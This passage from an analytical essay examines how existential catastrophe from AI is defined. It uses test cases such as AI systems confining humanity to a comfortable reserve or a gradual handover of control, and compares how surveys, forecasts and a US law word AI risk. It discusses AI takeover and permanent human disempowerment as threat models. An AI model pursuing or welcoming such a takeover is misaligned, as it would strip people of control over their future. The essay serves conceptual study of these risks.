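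A second repair is to measure losses from an earlier, fixed baseline. If we always compare expected value with the original 60, the total loss in case 6 passes 50% at the second step and would pass 90% at a seventh. A takeover that was already 95% likely leaves humanity 98% below the earlier baseline, so it counts as an existential catastrophe however predictable it had become.

The second step, however, takes away only 12.6 of the original 60, or 21%, which isn't a large loss by itself but brings the total past the threshold. With a fixed baseline, the question is therefore whether humanity is now in a catastrophic state, which resembles Bostrom's 2002 clause about outcomes more than a definition of an event.

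The repair also removes a result that Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted, that a second existential catastrophe can follow the first. When the last 2% hope vanishes in case 5, the loss is 1.98, only about 3% of the original 60. This can't count as a second catastrophe if every catastrophe must take away a large fraction of the original value. The repair also requires someone to choose a baseline date, and a date before the invention of nuclear weapons might give a different answer from one last year.

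A third possibility is to compare the future in which an event happens with the future in which it doesn't. For the takeover that was 95% likely, these are worth 1 and 100, so the loss is 99%, however likely the takeover was beforehand. But this method would also make every failure to achieve something wonderful a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise this objection to Bostrom's definition. They find it odd to say that a planet where life never arises is undergoing an existential catastrophe for billions of years.

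We could also classify a future by its endpoint instead of looking for a catastrophic event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints, including a permanent loss of human influence, and gives gradual disempowerment its own probability, separate from that of disempowerment after a sudden disaster. Case 6 then counts as an existential catastrophe because of how it ends. We wouldn't learn when the catastrophe happened or which decision to blame, but we may not need to if we only want to classify the outcome.

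For that purpose, treating the whole process as one event seems the best of these repairs. It doesn't change the formula, and it classifies cases 1 and 6 the same way when their end states are the same. For a predictable takeover, we can likewise use the probabilities from before it became likely. People deciding whether to take the next step instead need an estimate of how much expected value that step would remove, whether or not it crosses a threshold.

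### Whose probabilities?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people on a reserve may not know how poor their chances are. Greaves illustrates this with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact, advanced AI has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. People might reasonably go on hoping until the end of human history.

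Suppose people one day discover the truth. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, and they have only now learned of it. Whether the definition gives this result depends on which probabilities we use and how we suppose that an event happens.

Greaves shows that the obvious approach, tracking people's confidence over time and looking for sudden drops, fails badly. Extinction wouldn't count, because it leaves nobody whose confidence could drop. The takeover might not count either, since people remain hopeful, but the discovery would. If we used people's actual beliefs, reasonable or not, it would count as an existential catastrophe when someone became gloomy about humanity after a bad day.

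She therefore considers "evidential" probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone has worked this out. We then ask what those probabilities would be, supposing that the event happens. We can suppose this in two ways.

We can calculate the expected value lost through an event by conditioning or by counterfactual imaging. In conditioning, we treat the event as something we have learned and update on everything it indicates. In counterfactual imaging, we suppose that the event happens and change only its effects, keeping its causes and everything unconnected with it the same. More exactly, we take each possible world in which the event doesn't happen and move its probability to the worlds that might have resulted if it had. The same difference arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory where a choice is evidence of a reward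 but doesn't cause it.

Suppose that in Secret lock-in, the evidence gives a 20% chance that the dictatorship is permanent and the future is worth 0, and an 80% chance that people will overthrow it and recover their earlier prospects of 60. The expected value is then 48. If we condition on the discovery, we become certain that the dictatorship is permanent, so expected value falls to 0 and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. If we use imaging, the chance of permanence stays at 20%, because finding evidence of a lock-in doesn't create one. Expected value therefore stays at 48, and the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

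Imaging can still yield a loss if the discovery itself does damage. In the 80% of possibilities where the dictatorship could be overthrown, we have to imagine people finding misleading evidence. They might believe it and abandon a resistance that would have won. The discovery would then cause a real loss of expected value, which seems the right answer.

The loss also depends on how the event is described. Before the takeover, expected value was 60. If C is "a dictatorship takes over", expected value falls to 48, a loss of 20%. If C is "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can ever remove it", the loss is total. People who say that a secret lock-in was an existential catastrophe from the first day must be using the fuller description. The same applies to case 1 if the people on the reserve wrongly believe that the AI systems will return control in fifty years.

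Carlsmith worries that if we define a catastrophe as a fall in expected value by our own lights, bad news in general could count as one, such as learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Imaging avoids this, since measuring the universe doesn't change its size. He also suggests that we would need a standard for the probabilities, such as what someone would conclude after six months of thought.

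A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report raised the further worry that, if bad news can be a catastrophe, we should seemingly keep expected value high by refusing to investigate existential risks. In Secret lock-in, this wouldn't help because an investigation has a 20% chance of lowering expected value to 0 and an 80% chance of raising it to 60, which averages to the 48 that people started with. Greaves likewise says that we can't reduce the chance of the bad discovery without also giving up the chance of good news. She prefers imaging because it fits our intuitions better, and she doesn't think conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources.

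Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead use objective probabilities. In the online discussion, one of them said they did this to prevent discoveries from counting as catastrophes. On this view, the chance of recovery falls when the dictators secure their position, whatever anyone believes, and the discovery doesn't change it. But it is hard to say what an objective probability of humanity's recovery is. The reply in the discussion was that it might be something like an average over many hypothetical observers, or the view of an outsider who is well informed but doesn't know everything. Another participant doubted that averaging subjective opinions could produce anything objective.

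Greaves examines the objective version more closely. The chances can't come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic then whatever happens always had a probability of 1. Expected value would never change, and nothing could be a catastrophe. The chances would have to come from a higher level of description, the level at which a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. President Kennedy was presumably thinking at such a level when he put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But psychology, economics and political science might each give a different chance of escaping AI rule, and nobody has explained which one to use.

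She slightly prefers evidential probabilities with imaging but regards both approaches as reasonable. The choice makes little difference to the six test cases as described, because the descriptions already specify who has power and what chance humans have of regaining it. It matters a great deal for real people, who would have to classify their situation while living in it.

### Catastrophes that people already know about

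Evidential probabilities create a further puzzle once everyone knows what has happened. If a historian in case 1 applies the formula a century after the takeover, her evidence already includes the loss of influence, so the expected value of the future is 1. Supposing that the takeover happened adds nothing to her evidence, so the expected value is still 1. The formula therefore gives a loss of zero, and she seems forced to say that the takeover wasn't an existential catastrophe.

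Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". The direct solution is to make the judgement relative to a time. The takeover *was* an existential catastrophe, judged by the evidence people had before it happened or became inevitable. The historian should therefore measure the loss from 60, not from 1.

Greaves also compares the puzzle with an old problem in the philosophy of science. A theory can gain support from a fact that scientists knew long before anyone proposed the theory, yet on a simple account of evidence, a fact we are already certain of can't raise the probability of anything. She argues that this problem must have a solution and that a similar one should work here. The puzzle doesn't arise with objective chances, because we compare the chances at two dates and it doesn't matter what anyone knew later.

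### Judging by how things turn out

All these versions are *ex ante*, meaning they judge an event by the prospects at the time. An *ex post* definition judges an event by its actual result. Greaves formulates one in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

The ex post version avoids most of the difficulties about probability, because it doesn't depend on how likely the takeover was beforehand or require a choice between evidence and objective chance. But as with the strict reading of "permanently", people may never know whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe.

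Even in case 1, where humans will certainly never recover, we might never know whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. If we measure a loss against what would otherwise have happened, we need to know what humans would have done with their influence. In our example, they had a 60% chance of creating a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of creating one worth 0, so there is a 40% chance that the takeover improved the future slightly, from 0 to 1. Case 1 is clearly an existential catastrophe ex ante but only 60% likely to be one ex post, and we can't find out whether it was one from what later happens on the reserve.

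The ex post version can also include too much. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road. This slightly changes when various people meet, which changes who is born, and a century later one of the new people establishes a permanent dictatorship. Helping that person caused the loss of almost all value, so the ex post definition counts it as an existential catastrophe.

We might try to exclude it by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths were part of the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami. But Greaves points out that this rule would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the value lost in an existential catastrophe would have come long afterwards. It would certainly exclude a bloodless takeover that left everyone comfortable. We could instead require the harm to follow reasonably predictably from the event, but then we would be judging the event by its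 prospects again, and she thinks it would be more natural to use expected value from the start.

Case 6 is also a problem for the ex post version. If leaving out any one of the six steps would have stopped the handover, then each step caused the loss of almost the whole future, and humanity suffered six existential catastrophes. If other people would soon have taken the same step anyway, then perhaps no step caused the loss, and there were no existential catastrophes.

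People who want to prevent a loss of influence can mostly set this dispute aside. Greaves notes that existential *risk* is forward-looking on either definition. If a certain kind of takeover would probably destroy most of the future's value, making it less likely generally reduces existential risk, even for someone who would call the takeover a catastrophe only once that value turned out to be lost.

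## Checking which definition a survey, forecast or law uses

People who publish a probability of "existential risk from AI" rarely say whether it includes futures in which humans survive without influence. To find out, we need the exact wording of the question they answered. We can then apply that wording to the six cases, as we did with Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. It makes sense to compare two probabilities only after doing this for both.

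Journalists often change the wording without seeming to notice. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports this correctly in the body, but the summary above it gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The headline is about extinction, but everyone could survive an irreversible loss of control, as in case 1. Christiano may think extinction would follow, but his quoted words don't commit him to that.

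Some people state their definition explicitly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying". None of the six cases meets that definition.

Other well-known estimates are harder to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and a 10–25% chance from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Case 3 would surely qualify under both, but case 1 might not, because nobody in it experiences anything that feels like a catastrophe.

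A forecast's time limit and conditions also matter. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the researcher Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams expects governments to act, his overall estimate could be much lower than Irving's without contradicting his 70% figure.

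### What AI Impacts asks researchers

The most widely quoted probabilities come from the research project AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the newest survey. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results didn't come out until September 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes a survey whose organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The general question was how likely it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and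 the mean was 18.3%.

Each respondent gets one of three versions of this question at random. One version limits the period to the next hundred years. Another asks about humans' inability to control advanced AI, which seems to exclude case 4, where a few people control the AI very well. Portfolio reports that across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

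The words "similarly" and "severe" allow two readings, and only one includes case 1. If a disempowerment is severe when people lose nearly all their power, case 1 counts, because humans there have no say over anything beyond their reserve. If it is severe only when it is about as bad for people as extinction, case 1 doesn't count, because they live well.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction, a 3% chance of case 3 and a 20% chance of case 1. She should answer 25% on the first reading and 5% on the second. Her beliefs are the same under both readings, but her answers differ by more than any change in the median since the surveys began.

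The question is about the power of "the human species", not the value of the future, so it makes no difference whether the AI civilization in case 2 flourishes. On the first reading, case 2 counts just as much as case 1, although it probably isn't an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions. A researcher who hoped for worthy AI successors could sincerely give a high probability here and welcome that outcome.

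In case 4, the species as a whole arguably hasn't lost its power, because some of its members still have it. The survey results suggest that this ambiguity matters. Portfolio reports that around 70% of respondents found it a substantial or extreme concern that authoritarian regimes might use AI to control their populations, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Those concerns needn't involve anything global or permanent, but a respondent who feared a worldwide AI-assisted dictatorship would have had to guess whether to include it in their answer.

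Katja Grace, who leads the project, says in an FAQ on its methods that her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud while they answered. This is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but readers still can't separate extinction from disempowerment in the published numbers, or comfortable disempowerment from miserable disempowerment.

### Earlier rounds and how people report them

AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant, so its results are easier to compare with each other than with anyone else's. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the general question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far.

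The 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, used a different question. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median of 5% for "extremely bad" and 10% for "on balance bad". Someone thinking of case 1 could have counted it under either of these, or even under "neutral" if they thought the good lives on Earth made up for the loss of control. Later surveys kept this question alongside the newer one.

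Critics often say that worried researchers are more likely to respond. Grace replies in the *FAQ* that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that, in 2023, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is decent evidence that worried respondents don't explain the result, but it doesn't make the forecasts reliable, and Grace herself says people should treat them as rough estimates. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

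People who repeat the result often leave out the disempowerment half of the question. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, mentions only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet it describes the 2023 mean for the next hundred years, 14.4%, as an "extinction risk". Some respondents may have meant extinction, but others may have been thinking mostly of a future in which humans survive without power.

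Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers only extinction within the next ten years, while the survey asked AI researchers about extinction or severe disempowerment at any time. The same omission hides this difference and makes his view look typical of AI researchers, because their newest median is 10%. Someone who shared Hubinger's view and also thought disempowerment likely would have given the survey a much higher number.

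### The same question with other respondents

Repeating the survey's question with other respondents doesn't remove the ambiguity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers surveyed in 2023.

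Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, so the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. We therefore shouldn't treat their agreement as evidence about the risk. We also can't conclude that they agree about what the question covers, because a model can reproduce the number 10% without classifying a comfortable reserve as "severe" or not.

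Kauk also asked the models about the most likely cause of the outcome, which narrows things down a little. In 88% of answers they chose loss of control over AI, and in 10% they chose competitive pressure, which included companies automating human work until people depend on AI. Case 6 belongs mostly under competitive pressure. But we can't infer the outcome from the cause, because AI systems that escape human control might kill everyone, oppress everyone or leave everyone in peace on one planet.

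An audience at Harvard gave very different answers to an adapted version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The adapted version added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges instead of a free choice of number. The respondents had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the 2023 survey. Because all of these things differed, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the wording.

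A shorter wording would include more of the test cases. In February 2026, 59 people from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median probability of 25% to "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. Because this wording omits "severe", case 1 clearly counts, and so does case 2, however well the successors' lives go.

### Asking about the value of the future

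Rob Bensinger, a researcher and writer on AI risk, tried to avoid these problems by asking about value directly. Forty-four people working on long-term risks from AI answered his 2021 survey, which he reported in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. He asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, or because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

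Bensinger considered writing "existential risk", but he worried that people would take it to mean extinction. Under his wording, which is close to Bostrom's, case 1 counts if one happy planet is worth far less than what humanity could have achieved, while case 2 counts only if the successors' future falls far short of that. Human survival and power matter only through their effect on the value of the future.

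Whether Case 4 counts depends on which of the two questions a respondent is answering. The AI in that case does exactly what its deployers want, so even a ruined future wouldn't be due to AI systems disobeying them. Anyone who used only the question about disobedience to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe would miss one of the main ways AI might cause one.

In the comments, one reader couldn't tell whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future 99.9% as good as it could have been sounds excellent, but if the possible future is astronomically large, so is the missing 0.1%. Bensinger answered that he meant a large relative loss.

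Bensinger thought that losing 10% of humanity's potential would be enough for an existential catastrophe, but that losing 0.1% would not quite be. Others, following Ord, expected the term to mean that most of the value was gone, perhaps 90% of it. Bensinger replied that he found it odd to exclude a loss of 40%, and that in his experience it was more useful to distinguish losses of 40% from losses of 0.4% than losses of 90% from losses of 40%.

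Bensinger had left the word vague partly because he thought the exact threshold rarely mattered. If AI disasters almost always destroy 98% or more of the future's value, respondents will give the same probability for a 50% loss as for an 80% loss. Assuming such large losses is reasonable for case 1, but not for case 4 or for a version of case 2 in which the successors' future is half as good as ours might have been. One commenter suggested asking again with thresholds of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and Bensinger agreed that a number would have helped.

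The respondents gave notably higher probabilities than people had in three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions. This may be entirely because the respondents were specialists, but one commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suggested another explanation, that humans are unlikely to set up the future perfectly and that small differences in how they do it could have huge effects. A person who believes this will expect the future to fall drastically short of its potential even if AI never harms anyone.

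### Counting deaths and output

Forecasters who want to score predictions need outcomes they can check, so they often define catastrophe by numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well experts and practised forecasters predict events. In 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. A bloodless takeover wouldn't count, and neither would the slow handover in case 6. An AI-caused war that killed a billion people would count even if humanity fully recovered from it.

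The institute used a definition closer to Ord's in a 2024 study of why informed people disagree about AI risk. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse meant that, before 2100, either annual world output fell below $1 trillion or the human population fell below one million, and then stayed there for at least a million years.

Case 1 is far from these limits, because billions of people live well on the reserve and the AI economy around them would presumably be far larger than today's. Case 3 also falls outside the definition if the rulers keep billions of people alive in misery and the economy stays productive. The definition fits extinction and Ord's unrecoverable collapse quite well, but it leaves out his third type, the unrecoverable dystopia. A forecaster in that study could therefore give "existential catastrophe" a very low probability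 while being almost certain that humans will lose all influence forever.

Definitions that count both deaths and money have the same gap, and they also include events that are not existential. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI over the next five years at 10%, unless people introduce more safeguards. The survey defined that as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a sufficiently expensive software failure would count. The 10% estimate happens to match the newest AI Impacts median, but the two are almost unrelated.

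Legal definitions can be just as narrow. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. All six test cases fall outside this definition, including the most brutal version of case 3.

The Act also has a wider term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization around the world. Case 3 easily fits this definition. Case 1 is arguable, because a lawyer could say that losing control of the future sets civilization back, or that it doesn't because billions of people have lives as good as ever. In Case 6, it is again hard to identify an event. Anyone relying on the Act would have to check which term a particular duty uses, because "existential" is the narrower term in the Act, whereas in Bostrom's work it covers much more than extinction.

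The table applies four of these wordings to the test cases:

| Case | Extinction only | AI Impacts: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Bensinger: future worth drastically less | Deaths of at least 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Comfortable reserve** | No | Yes, if "severe" refers to lost power and not to suffering | Yes, if one planet of good lives is a small part of what was possible | No, unless the takeover was bloody |
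| **2. Valuable successors** | No | As case 1 | Only if their future is far less valuable | As case 1 |
| **3. Miserable subjects** | No | Yes, if AI systems rule | Yes, unless the rulers flourish | Only if the rulers kill that many |
| **4. Small ruling group** | No | Unclear, as some humans keep power | Depends on what the group does, and on which of the two reasons applies | Only if the group kills that many |
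| **5. Slim chance of recovery** | No | As case 1, if a 2% chance is still "similarly permanent" | Very probably, but certain only if humans never recover | As case 1 |
| **6. Gradual loss** | No | As case 1 | As case 1 | No |

### What "P(doom)" can hide

Many people give a single number for AI risk, their "P(doom)", without saying what they count as doom. Vladimir Nesov's *Levels of Doom* separates three outcomes that people mix up: extinction, permanent disempowerment and "eutopia", a really good future.

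Disempowerment causes confusion because people disagree about whether it counts as a catastrophe. Some assume it leads to extinction. Others already have little influence over the world and are fine, so a future of comfortable powerlessness sounds to them like a good outcome. Nesov counts a future as eutopia only if humans who want to become far more capable beings are free to do so, with no permanent limit on how much they can matter. The reserve in case 1 fails that standard, however pleasant it is.

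A low P(doom) can therefore go with a very high existential risk in Bostrom's sense. Nesov, for example, put extinction at 15–30%, which is similar to many other estimates in the field. He thought that perhaps 90% of the remaining probability was permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive with a trivial share of the universe's resources. If doom includes both outcomes, his P(doom) is roughly 92%.

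He argues that AI systems that controlled the reachable galaxies would need only a small fraction of their resources to keep humanity alive, so even a slight concern for humans might be enough. Giving humans a large share of those galaxies would require the systems to give up much more. He therefore thinks something like case 1 or case 2 is more likely than either extinction or a future in which humans share power.

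One critic replied that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if an AI system escaped human control, took most of the universe and still respected our boundaries, so there is little point in having a category for that outcome. Nesov answered that an outcome being unlikely is no reason to change what a word means. People who disagree about the future need to use the same word for the same thing, or they can't find out that they disagree. I think Nesov's position is stronger, even if the critic is right about the odds.

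The same critic also objected to the word "existential". When we call a war existential for a country, we mean that it could destroy the country, not that it could limit its future growth. The critic thought Bostrom had picked a misleading name, and that most people who now use it mean something closer to extinction. A defender of the original meaning replied that the term was meant to group together all the ways humanity could fail to achieve its potential, and that we need a word for that. Both seem right, so there is good reason to spell out the outcome whenever the difference could matter.

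Asking about "takeover" doesn't solve the problem either. In another exchange, a participant put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40%, defining takeover as AI systems gaining resources by largely illegitimate means. This definition includes outcomes in which many humans survive, but excludes a future in which AI systems come to own everything through honest trade, which is one way case 6 could happen. Nesov wanted to ask only what humans are left with at the end, since very capable AI systems could make almost any process look legitimate.

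Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much one person's answer can vary with the question. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. For the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future.

The first two numbers are nearly the same but refer to different outcomes. Christiano attributed 11 of the 20 percentage points to deaths from a takeover and the other 9 to causes such as more destructive wars. By his figures, about half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive, in situations that might resemble case 1, 2 or 3.

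The 46% comes closest to Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because it is about the future as a whole and doesn't require anyone to die. It is more than twice as high as either of the other two figures, so quoting only the 20% would make Christiano sound much less worried about existential catastrophe than he was. Comparing the 46% with Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% would also be misleading, because Carlsmith's estimate covers only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended.
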